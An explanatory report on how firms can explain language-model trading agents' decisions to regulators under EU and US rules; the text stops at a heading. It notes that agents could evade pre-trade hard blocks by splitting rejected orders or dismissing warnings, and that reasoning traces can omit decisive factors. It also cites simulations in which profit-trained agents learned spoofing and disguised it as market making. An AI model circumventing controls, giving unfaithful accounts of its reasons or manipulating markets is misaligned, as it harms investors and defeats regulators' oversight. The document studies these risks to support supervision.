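# Explaining the decisions of language-model agents to regulators: when a record of actions is enough and when reasons are required

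## What a regulator can ask for and what an agent can supply

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained to continue text, to take actions over several steps. The model writes text, and the surrounding software turns some of it into tool calls, such as placing an order or querying a database. Firms are starting to use these agents to trade, advise clinicians and decide on credit. Regulators already supervise all three activities and expect a firm to account for what happens in its name. It is less clear what the firm has to show. A rule may require it to show what the system did, why it did it, or only how well it performs.

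Decisions by older automated systems were easier to explain to a regulator. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of research on trading agents, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind the existing regimes: the logic of a decision is written down, the firm's reconciled books hold the system's state, and a tested version always does the same thing given the same inputs. None of these holds for agents. Nobody wrote down the logic, an agent may carry stored beliefs between sessions that are not in the books, and its decisions do not reliably repeat. The survey also compares the main supervisory texts and finds none that prescribes a record format for agents or sets out how an examiner should test an agent's account of its own decisions.

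### From a prompt to an action

Each step starts with a prompt, the text that the software assembles for the model. It can hold the firm's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, a list of available tools and the results of earlier tool calls. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

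pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next moves: looking up the order (scored 2.5), escalating the case (1.35), asking for clarification (1.0) and denying the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent, so the agent does something other than look up the order in more than one run in three, even on the same input. The probability of looking up the order rises to 87 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45 percent at a temperature of 2.

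Sampling a different token may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply. In an agent, the software parses the finished text into a tool call, runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt, so one different token can lead the agent to call a different tool, get different information and take different steps from then on.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the highest-scoring token every time, but it does not guarantee that a second run will match the first. Model providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware rounds its arithmetic. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Runs can also differ because live prices move and providers update their models. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a run does repeat exactly when the model, prompt, random seed and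 computing conditions are the same. However, a firm that rents its model controls only some of these. Providers could force identical outputs, but doing so can slow processing. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required identical outputs cut the whole batch's throughput by 56 percent.

An agent run several times on the same case can reach the same decision through different actions. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs on invented compliance and data-repair cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 on the data-repair task, all three runs of a case reached the same decision 84 percent of the time but used the same sequence of tools only 26 percent of the time. In one case, a trade with a negative price, every run ended with the record in quarantine, but only one included a call to alert a human. The models are old by now and the rates will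 differ for newer ones, but anyone who checks only final decisions could still miss differences of this kind.

### Five kinds of evidence about one sale

Suppose an agent working for an asset manager sells 10,000 shares at 10:02, and a regulator asks about the sale. The firm could hand over an action record, test results for the system, a list of the factors that mattered, the agent's reasoning trace, or an account of the model's internal computation.

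The action record is the log of what the agent received, did and produced, with times, versions and approvals. For this sale, it would hold the prices and news the agent had read, the model's version and settings, each tool call and its result, the order, the name of anyone who approved it and the broker's confirmation. A regulator can use the record to establish whether the order stayed within the agent's limits and whether a particular headline arrived before 10:02, but not which inputs led to the sale. The record's value also depends on who can alter it. Ren and colleagues treat a log that the agent can rewrite as no better than the agent's own account, and they rank confirmation from an exchange or broker highest. None of the studies they reviewed logged the inputs, the reasoning, the intent behind the order, the model version and any human intervention together.

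Test results describe the agent over many runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures covering consistency between runs, robustness to faults and rewording, the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, and the severity of its violations. Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Across 15 models, they found that two years of progress in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

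Such results depend on the number of runs. Khatchadourian calculates that a system which gives its usual answer 90 percent of the time will give the same answer across three runs in 73 percent of cases, but across eight runs in only 43 percent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports also cover recurring failures and prohibited actions, both attempted and blocked. A regulator could learn from these reports how often the agent tries to exceed its limits, but not whether the 10:02 sale was a mistake. Statistics can be used to justify or condemn a system, as Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues argued in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), but they cannot determine blame for a particular decision.

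A list of factors gives reasons in terms of inputs. For example, the falling price might have counted for most and the headline for a little. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes three common ways to produce such a list after the decision. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. LIME alters the inputs slightly and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output. The paper warns that small changes in the data can produce drastically different explanations.

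An agent's decisions can also vary by chance, so rerunning the 10:02 decision once without the headline proves little. If the agent sold in 80 of 100 reruns with the headline and in 15 of 100 without it, the firm could say that the headline made a sale much more likely, but it could not be certain that the headline caused this particular sale.

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer or action. For the sale, it might be a paragraph about weak earnings and the need to cut the position. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, grant that traces are useful because an expert can check the steps and an engineer can look for errors in them. The trace can also influence the action, since each token in it becomes part of the context for the next. But the process doesn't guarantee that the trace mentions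 everything that influenced the action, and experiments have found traces that leave out a decisive factor. Ren and colleagues class stated reasoning as "a claim to test, not a record". The firm may not hold the trace if its provider supplies only a reasoning summary, which is a shortened or rewritten version. If a compliance officer asks the agent the next day why it sold, the agent generates an after-the-fact explanation in a new run.

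An account of the internal computation would follow the decision through the model's numerical operations. Researchers have managed this for small tasks. Barez and colleagues cite work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table with separate addition steps, but described a different method when asked. For the 10:02 sale, such an account might reveal an influence that the trace omits. Producing one usually requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents its model lacks. It is also more than the law has normally required. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that nobody asks a human decision-maker for the flow of signals through their neurons.

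### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that are often confused. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its output, while a plausible explanation is one that a reader finds convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. The same applies to the share sale, because a fluent but false explanation might end the inquiry, whereas a muddled one would prompt more questions.

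Reading an explanation carefully will not reveal whether it is faithful. Anyone who could judge that by reading would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, although the highlighting has no connection to how the model works.

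One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to delete the input it presents as decisive and check whether the output changes. Such tests are indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so measuring it remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful and prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given use.

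Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the reasoning in a faithful trace must also be correct. The older definition is more useful to a regulator, because an investigator wants an accurate account of a bad decision.

### Explainability and interpretability

Official documents more often use "explainability" and "interpretability", but they disagree about what these terms mean. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain to a human why a model produced its output, and interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand how the model's inner workings produced it. A small decision tree is interpretable because a reader can follow its branches, while a large language model is not, though a firm may still be able to explain some of its outputs. Both properties are matters of degree, so a supervisor may well find that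 a model is explainable or interpretable "to a certain extent".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two words the other way round. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, uses "explainability" for how a system made a decision, "interpretability" for why, and "transparency" for what happened. If a regulator asked for "explainability", a firm that follows the BIS paper would prepare reasons for the sale, while a firm that follows NIST would describe the mechanism.

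### Five purposes of a demand for explanation

Explanations take time and money to produce, and the law does not require them for every decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society expects one when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing whether it was wrong has some value, and there is reason to suspect an error. The content an explanation needs depends on what the person asking wants to do with it.

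Limiting harm is the purpose that requires the least insight into an agent's reasons. A pre-trade control, which automatically blocks or flags an order before it reaches the market, can stop an oversized sale whatever caused it. Test results indicate how often the agent attempts such orders, and the action record shows whether the control worked. Knowing the agent's reasons may still help engineers fix the fault.

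A regulator may instead want to assign responsibility for a loss. Under strict liability, which US law applies to some defective products, a company that caused an injury must pay whether or not it acted wrongly, so its reasons are irrelevant. A rule that made a firm liable for everything its agent does would work in much the same way, and the action record would largely be enough to apply it. Reasons matter when liability depends on fault, because it then makes a difference whether the agent reasoned badly or received a false price from a data vendor. A good action record can also reveal the false price, however.

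Intent is harder to prove because the record of an order can look the same whether a trader sold 10,000 shares to reduce risk or to push the price down. The reasoning trace is the obvious place to look for an agent's purpose, so an unfaithful trace is most harmful here. A regulator could clear an agent that was manipulating the market because its trace sounded innocent, or find against one because of incriminating text that had no bearing on the order.

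Explanations also let a professional check advice. A doctor who receives a treatment recommendation can judge whether it suits the patient by comparing the stated reasons with the patient's chart and the medical guidelines. That check has some value even if the model did not reach its recommendation for those reasons. Khatchadourian proposes a measure that fits this purpose, the share of checkable claims in an output that the evidence from the same run supports. He calls it "evidence-conditioned faithfulness", but it is not faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because every claim could be true while the output omits the deciding factor. The doctor must also resist automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions.

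Finally, a person may want to contest a decision, such as a refused loan. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on the regulation of AI in the public sector, reports that design and policy frameworks treat explanation as what makes such a challenge possible. The applicant needs to know which factors mattered in their own case, and general test results are little help with that. A counterfactual explanation can give those factors in a sentence. In an example that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote, an applicant was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have been offered it with an income of £45,000. Such an explanation has to be faithful because people act on it. An applicant who raises their income to £45,000, with everything else unchanged, can reasonably expect the loan, and a second refusal would mean the first explanation was wrong.

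## Algorithmic trading: limits, tests and order records

The rules on algorithmic trading exist mainly to limit harm to markets, and they seldom require a firm to explain why it sent an order. A mistaken order can move prices within seconds, before anyone could ask for reasons. Regulators in the EU and the US therefore make firms test their systems, block orders that exceed set limits and keep records of who or what sent each order. The purpose of an order matters mainly when regulators suspect market manipulation or insider dealing, which separate rules cover.

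In the EU, the main duties are in Article 17 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which requires firms that trade by algorithm to have resilient systems, suitable trading limits and controls that prevent erroneous orders. RTS 6, a set of technical standards in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), sets out the details and has applied since January 2018. Neither text deals specifically with AI. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, explained how it interprets them in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). The briefing is not binding, but ESMA encourages supervisors to use it in authorisations and inspections.

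### Which agents the rules cover

Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic when a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. A tool that only points out opportunities to a trader doesn't count as algorithmic trading, provided the execution isn't algorithmic. A language model that suggests selling a share but leaves the trader to choose the size and price is therefore outside the algorithmic trading rules.

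Human approval alone does not take an agent outside the rules. ESMA considers trading algorithmic even when a trader must authorise each order, because the algorithm has still determined the order's parameters. It expects some firms to argue otherwise. The agent that sold 10,000 shares at 10:02 would fall under the rules even if a trader had approved the sale.

The asset manager would also remain fully responsible if it rented the model. ESMA expects a firm that uses someone else's algorithm to understand and control the algorithm's design, testing and operation, and to have a contract that gives it enough information to prove compliance. That will be difficult if the provider reveals little about how it built the model or changes the model without notice.

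### Testing an agent that does not repeat itself

RTS 6 requires a firm to test a trading algorithm before deployment and after any substantial update. The tests must show that the algorithm behaves as intended, follows the trading venue's rules, does not contribute to disorderly trading and still works in stressed markets. The firm carries out most of this testing away from its live systems. It also checks that its software communicates properly with the venue's, and once a year it tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Before launch, the firm must limit the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses.

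A firm can pass all of these tests without explaining any decision. But a pass is weaker evidence for an agent than for a conventional algorithm, because the agent may act differently the next time it receives the same inputs. Suppose an agent places a prohibited order in one run out of every 1,000. The chance that 500 independent test runs include no such order is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. The firm would need about 3,000 runs to reduce that chance to 5 percent. RTS 6 does not set a number of runs, so a firm could formally comply with far too few.

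For each material change to its trading software, a firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. ESMA counts retraining a machine-learning component or replacing an outside provider among the changes that may require new tests, and it warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. If a model provider releases a new version overnight, the firm can comply only if it learns of the change or can keep using the old version until it has tested the new one.

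Every year the firm must also assess its own systems. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors check it and its senior management approves it. An annex to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) lists what the firm must consider, including how it has coded its algorithms, which inputs they rely on and how far it depends on third parties. ESMA wants supervisors to examine how firms have considered AI in this assessment. The firm must therefore give an account of its agent's design and controls, but not of particular orders.

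### Blocking an order whatever the reason for it

Pre-trade controls depend less on understanding the agent than any other part of the regime. RTS 6 requires price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and limits on the value and volume of each order and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires an execution throttle, which disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

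ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which firms must have, from soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A hard block stops an order that exceeds a limit. The trader cannot override it, and any change to the limit has to involve the risk and compliance departments. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may then go ahead. ESMA recommends that going ahead take some effort, such as entering the order again. RTS 6 lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only for a specific trade, after the risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

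In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London tried to sell $58 million of shares and mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which fined the bank in 2024, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion in portions before the trader cancelled the order. The bank had no hard block to reject the whole order, and the trader had dismissed a pop-up warning without having to read all of it. The sales set off a flash crash in Nordic markets, which led ESMA and the national supervisors to review firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. The 2026 briefing draws on that review.

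An agent could weaken both kinds of block. If the software reports a rejected order to the agent as a tool result, the agent may resend the same quantity as two smaller orders. ESMA says traders must not be able to get round a hard block by slicing an order, and a firm would have to hold its agent to the same standard. A soft block fails if the agent can dismiss the warning itself, because no human then has to consider it.

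Firms also slice orders in normal trading. To avoid moving the price, they divide a large "parent" order into "child" orders and send them one at a time. Suppose a firm allows at most €5 million for a parent order and €500,000 for a child order. Its agent should sell 40,000 shares at €50 (€2 million), but it adds a zero and orders the sale of 400,000 (€20 million). The execution algorithm divides this into 50 child orders of 8,000 shares. Each is worth €400,000, which is within the child limit, although the parent order is four times the parent limit. If the firm checks only child orders, all 50 reach the market.

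Checking the parent order would stop this mistake, but not a loop. Suppose the agent correctly orders the sale of 80,000 shares, worth €4 million, and the execution algorithm divides this into ten equal child orders. A fault prevents the algorithm from registering completed sales, so it keeps sending child orders. The parent order and each child order are within their limits. To catch the fault, the firm must add up the child orders and compare the total with the parent order. If the price stays at €50, the eleventh child order would bring the total to €4.4 million, and the control would block it.

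| Check | Mistaken parent order of €20 million | Correct parent order of €4 million, looping algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Each child order is at most €500,000 | Passes | Passes |
| The parent order is at most €5 million | Blocks the order before slicing | Passes |
| Child orders add up to no more than the parent | Passes | Blocks the eleventh child order |

ESMA expects firms to carry out all three checks. But the checks assume that a parent order exists, and an agent might split a sale itself by calling the order tool 50 times. The firm would then have no parent order to check unless it made the agent register the total before the first sale. The firm could also limit the agent's total sales over a period, which would work without a registered total.

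If an order gets past these controls, the firm must be able to detect the problem and stop the trading. RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds of an event that suggests disorderly trading, and a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. Cancelling orders does not prevent an agent from sending new ones, so the firm also needs a way to shut the agent down. RTS 6 requires the firm to be able to do this without disrupting the market.

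### What an order record contains

A firm can use the kill function selectively only if it knows which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. A supervisor can use the same information to connect disorderly trading with a particular strategy. High-frequency trading firms must record every order in a standard format, which the Commission sets out in an annex, and keep the records for five years. The format has fields for the instrument, the price, whether the order is to buy or sell, and a code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. Times are given to the microsecond. A firm whose agent takes several seconds to reason about a sale may not count as a high-frequency trader, but it still has the general duties to keep records of orders.

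Firms include similar identifying codes when they report completed transactions to regulators. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the UK version of the EU rule, requires a firm to give each set of code or trading strategy a unique identifier, use it consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm. A companion rule, the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction*, requires the firm to identify separately the person or algorithm that decided how to carry out the trade. For the 10:02 sale, the report could show that the agent chose to sell and that a conventional algorithm chose the venue.

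Each firm assigns its own codes to its algorithms. If ten asset managers rented the same language model and their agents all sold the same share after the same headline, the reports would show ten unrelated algorithms. A supervisor would need to know the model and version behind each code to see what the sales had in common.

These records have no field for reasons. But Article 17 lets supervisors require a description of a firm's trading strategies, limits, controls and tests, and request further information about its algorithmic trading at any time. That information could include a reasoning trace if the firm has one. However, neither Article 17 nor RTS 6 names reasoning traces among the records a firm must keep, so a trace might no longer exist when a supervisor asks for it.

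### The US rules and the dispute over source code

The nearest US equivalent to the EU's pre-trade controls is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). It requires brokers with access to a trading venue to reject orders that exceed set credit or capital limits, or that appear erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. According to an FAQ by SEC staff, the controls must also block orders in securities that the broker or its customer may not trade, and send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. With limited exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a broker could not simply rely on limits that a customer had written into an agent's prompt.

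The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a US trading firm whose software failed in August 2012 in much the same way as the looping algorithm above. A faulty update had reactivated old code that no longer tracked how much of a parent order its child orders had filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC's case rested on missing controls and inadequate procedures, and it did not have to show that anyone at Knight had a bad reason for sending the orders.

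US regulators can follow orders across firms through the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that the SEC required in 2012 after regulators had struggled to reconstruct the flash crash of May 2010 from separate firms' records. The database tracks each order in US-listed shares and options from its origin through any routing, change, cancellation or execution, and links the order to a customer. The required data cover the order's terms and timing, but not the algorithm code that EU rules require or any statement of reasons. If an agent sold shares, the database would complement the firm's own record of the agent's actions.

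Under the SEC's oversight, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) handles most supervision of US brokerage firms' staff and systems. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business, and another rule requires the people mainly responsible for designing equity trading algorithms to register as securities traders. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) confirms that these rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. It suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs, which may include logging them and recording which model version the firm used and when.

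FINRA also identifies agents' reasoning as a problem for auditors, because complicated tasks with several steps can make outcomes "difficult to trace or explain". It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, where to involve a human and how to restrict what the agent can do. It does not tell firms to obtain the reasoning trace or to show that an agent's stated reasons are faithful. A log of outputs may still contain the trace if the model provider supplies it.

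In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, proposed a rule that would have given regulators more insight into how trading algorithms reach their decisions. Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, would have required firms to keep their algorithms' source code and show it to the CFTC or the Department of Justice on request, without a subpoena. Trading firms objected that the code was among their most valuable secrets and that a government agency might fail to protect it. A revised proposal in 2016 would have required either a subpoena or a special request approved by a vote of the commissioners, but the opposition continued. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT and instead adopted principles that require exchanges to prevent and detect disruptions, apply pre-trade controls to electronic orders and notify the CFTC of significant disruptions.

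The CFTC would learn less from the source code of a language-model agent than from that of a conventional algorithm. An investigator can find the condition that triggered a sale in a conventional algorithm's code. The code around a language model shows which tools, instructions and limits the agent had, but the choice to sell came from the model, and an investigator can't read the condition for a sale in its billions of numerical parameters.

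### How much explanation ESMA expects

ESMA notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, so the Act's strict duties for high-risk systems do not apply to it. The list of high-risk uses is open to review every year. Transparency duties may still apply if a trading system interacts directly with people. On this reading, the Act would not require the asset manager to explain the 10:02 sale.

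In paragraph 50 of its briefing, ESMA derives a demand for explanation from a trading rule, Article 2 of RTS 6, which requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms operate and to stay in contact with colleagues who know the technical details. ESMA concludes that the algorithms "should be explainable" and that the firm must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their decision-making. It does not define "explainable" or describe an adequate explanation.

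Under a modest interpretation, a compliance officer should be able to describe the system, including what information the agent receives, which model it uses, what orders it can place and which controls apply. Under a stricter one, "decision-making" would cover individual decisions, so the firm would need reasons for the 10:02 sale.

The modest interpretation fits the text better. A duty of general understanding for compliance staff is a weak basis for demanding reasons for every order, and a non-binding briefing cannot create a new duty. ESMA also acknowledges that some firms already use neural networks and generative AI to produce trading signals, and asks them to consider the risks when they design their pre-trade controls. If "explainable" meant that staff had to understand a model's inner workings, firms could hardly use these techniques. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Algorithmic trading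 and artificial intelligence*, similarly reads the paragraph as extending the duty of understanding to how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

Even so, a plain description of the system may not be enough, because ESMA asks how AI influences decisions. When a model only supplies a signal, the firm can point to the rule by which a conventional algorithm buys or sells once the signal passes a threshold. An agent that makes the whole decision has no such rule. Its firm could instead rerun many test cases with and without particular inputs, as with the 10:02 headline, and report which kinds of news make a sale more likely. That would give compliance staff evidence of what influences the agent without relying on its reasoning trace. It would not establish why the agent sold at 10:02, but paragraph 50 probably doesn't require that.

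### The industry's case for watching outputs

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, would put less weight on explanation. Its *AI in Trading* (February 2026) argues that attempts to explain complex models' internal decision-making will run into practical limits, so firms should focus more on monitoring outputs and on independent controls in proportion to the risk. The review is based on discussions with practitioners from FMSB's member firms, which would bear the cost of stricter explanation duties. It is therefore better evidence of how those firms use AI than of what regulators should require.

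The argument is strongest for forecasts. A firm may be unable to say which factors led a model to predict a price, but it can later compare the prediction with the actual price. Until then, controls outside the model can limit the damage from a bad forecast. A decision to sell is harder to judge this way, because the price may fall after a careless sale or rise after a sensible one. The firm can therefore assess the agent only over many trades, and only if it has decided what counts as a good result.

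FMSB also says validation should show, at a minimum, that a model's outputs are reproducible under equivalent conditions. Agents may not meet this standard, because a firm that rents a language model often cannot reproduce those conditions exactly. The firm could check whether the agent makes the same decision in, say, 95 percent of repeated runs, but that is a looser standard than FMSB proposes.

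FMSB's case studies show that output controls are not enough on their own. In one, two dealers set bond prices using reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. Both models react to the same signals and withdraw from the market together, which makes prices more volatile. Each dealer's orders could stay within its limits throughout. FMSB regards this as a familiar problem with automated trading and would manage it through model validation and monitoring. But it concedes that such autonomy would raise questions about how to test the system and whether its controls were reasonably designed.

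In another case study, a system searches a dealer's client notes, emails and trading history to help set prices. It finds that a client has been trading less and recommends offering that client a worse price. FMSB acknowledges that the dealer may struggle to explain the change or show that it was fair. A limit on prices would not help, because the client is asking why it received a worse price than a similar client.

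ESMA and FMSB disagree less in practice than their wording suggests. RTS 6 already requires most of the independent controls that FMSB favours, and on the modest interpretation, ESMA demands an explanation of the system rather than of each order. They would disagree more about an agent whose firm could show good test results but could not say which kinds of information influenced it. Under FMSB's approach, such an agent might be acceptable if its controls were strong enough, while paragraph 50 suggests that a supervisor should not accept it.

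### Agents in retail accounts

FMSB reported in February 2026 that generative AI was not understood to be in use in direct trading in wholesale markets, where banks and other institutions trade with each other. By late July, the US retail broker Robinhood had introduced AI trading tools and lawmakers were questioning the SEC about the safety of agentic trading, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* identifies them as Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee, whose concerns included investor protection and the accountability of AI developers. FINRA has since addressed AI agents again in its oversight report for 2027 and wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI, according to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026).

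The existing controls still apply when a customer's agent sends an order, because a broker must check every order, whoever or whatever composed it. But these controls are mainly meant to protect the market and the broker. An agent that puts a retired customer's entire savings of $40,000 into one risky share would probably not breach a price collar or a maximum order value. FINRA warns that agents may act beyond what the user intended or authorised. An action record can help show whether this happened, provided it includes the customer's instructions as well as the order.

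Reasons become more important if the broker's own agent recommended the share. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker that makes a recommendation to a retail customer needs a reasonable basis for believing that it is in that customer's best interest, so test results for thousands of other customers would not be enough. The broker could justify the recommendation by citing the customer's circumstances and the share's risks and costs, which an investigator could check without knowing how the model reached its answer.

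If customers connect their own agent, the broker may have made no recommendation, and the records may not show that an agent was involved. Under the FCA version of the EU reporting rule, a firm must identify the algorithm behind an investment decision only if the algorithm operates within the firm and decides for the firm or under a client's discretionary mandate. A customer's own agent meets neither condition, so the firm would not have to give it a code.

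## Market abuse: when the law asks about purpose

An agent can stay within every trading limit and still manipulate a market. Each of its orders might have a sensible price and size, and the firm's records might correctly attribute them to the agent, even though the orders serve only to mislead other traders. Whether that is illegal can depend on why the agent placed them, and order records have no field for reasons. Insider dealing, which is trading on important information that is not yet public, raises the same difficulty. Lawmakers and courts have reduced how much a regulator must prove about purpose, but they had human traders in mind.

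### One pattern of orders under two laws

Suppose an agent wants to buy five oil futures contracts, each for 1,000 barrels, when the price is €70.00 a barrel. It places an order to buy them at €69.95, then places orders to sell 200 contracts at €70.03, €70.02 and €70.01. Other traders see far more selling than buying and lower their prices, so the agent gets its five contracts at €69.95. It cancels the sell orders within a second. It has saved €250 and can repeat the pattern thousands of times.

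This looks like spoofing, which US law has prohibited on futures markets since 2010. The statute defines spoofing as bidding or offering with "the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", and the trader must have that intent when placing the order. If the agent wanted to sell 200 contracts and withdrew because of a news report, the cancellation was lawful, although the order data for that second could look the same. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit contrasted spoofing with a stop-loss order, which sells a holding once the price reaches a certain level. A trader intends a stop-loss order to execute if that happens, whereas a spoofer never intends the large orders to execute.

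The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, in the consolidated version on EUR-Lex (2024), prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Its examples include algorithmic orders and cancellations that make it harder for others to identify genuine orders. The prohibition does not mention intent, so a supervisor could begin with what the 200 contracts did to the market. To defend itself, the firm would have to establish both that it had legitimate reasons and that its behaviour conformed with a market practice that a national authority has formally accepted.

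Purpose still matters under the EU rule. Even an honest large order can move the price, so an offer to sell 200 contracts is misleading only if the agent was unwilling to sell them. An annex to *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the original text of the same law, lists indicators of manipulation that investigators must consider but that do not necessarily prove it. In practice, a US prosecutor must prove what the trader intended, while an EU firm whose orders had a misleading effect may have to justify them.

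### What the programmer added in the Coscia case

For about ten weeks in 2011, Michael Coscia used two computer programs to trade futures in much the same way as the agent above. In one round of copper trading, large buy orders raised the price and he sold five contracts. He then offered 184 contracts for sale, which pushed the price back down, and bought five back. The round took about two-thirds of a second. He repeated this pattern tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

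On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36 percent of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08 percent of his large ones. Fewer than 1 percent of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, while 65 percent of other high-frequency traders' large orders did. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, a ratio that never exceeded 2.64 for other participants.

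Coscia replied that his orders were real. Anyone could trade against them, and thousands of times someone did. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders, so a high cancellation rate was weak evidence of a crime. The gap between his small and large orders was harder to explain, but he told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission he had noticed that more trading took place when one side of the market was larger than the other.

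Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, gave evidence of their purpose that the data lacked. He testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were there to "pump" the market. He also said the programs cancelled a large order after a set time (usually some milliseconds), when part of it had traded, or when the small order had traded completely. A trader who wants to sell has no reason to cancel the rest of an order because someone has started buying. When the Commission asked Coscia about this design, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

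A jury convicted him, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction and a three-year prison sentence. The court held that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing, but the evidence as a whole allowed the jury to infer intent. At the hearing, Judge Kenneth Ripple had pointed to Park's testimony as critical, according to Law360's *7th Circ Spoofing Decision Buoys Govt Crackdown* (2017).

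When an agent does the trading, prosecutors may have no witness like Park. If a firm's prompt told the agent to use large orders as decoys, the prompt would provide similar evidence of purpose to his testimony. But the firm might have told it only to make money. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) cites a simulation in which a trading program, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit, discovered spoofing without being told to do it. It needed only the ability to place and cancel orders. In another simulation, a model learned to disguise its spoofing as market making, the ordinary practice of offering both to buy and to sell. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a profit-trained agent that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. These were specialised trading models rather than language-model agents, but they show that a harmful strategy can emerge without anyone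 at the firm asking for it.

An investigator could still recover part of what Park described by rerunning the agent. Suppose it cancels the 200 contracts in 95 of 100 reruns in which the small order has traded, but in only 10 of 100 in which it hasn't. The large orders would then appear to depend on the small one, whatever the agent wrote about them. A genuine seller who had just bought five more contracts would have more to sell, so the purchase would be no reason to cancel. Like the reruns of the 10:02 sale, these would show only a tendency, and the investigator would need the saved prompts and the same version of the model.

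### Presumptions about inside information

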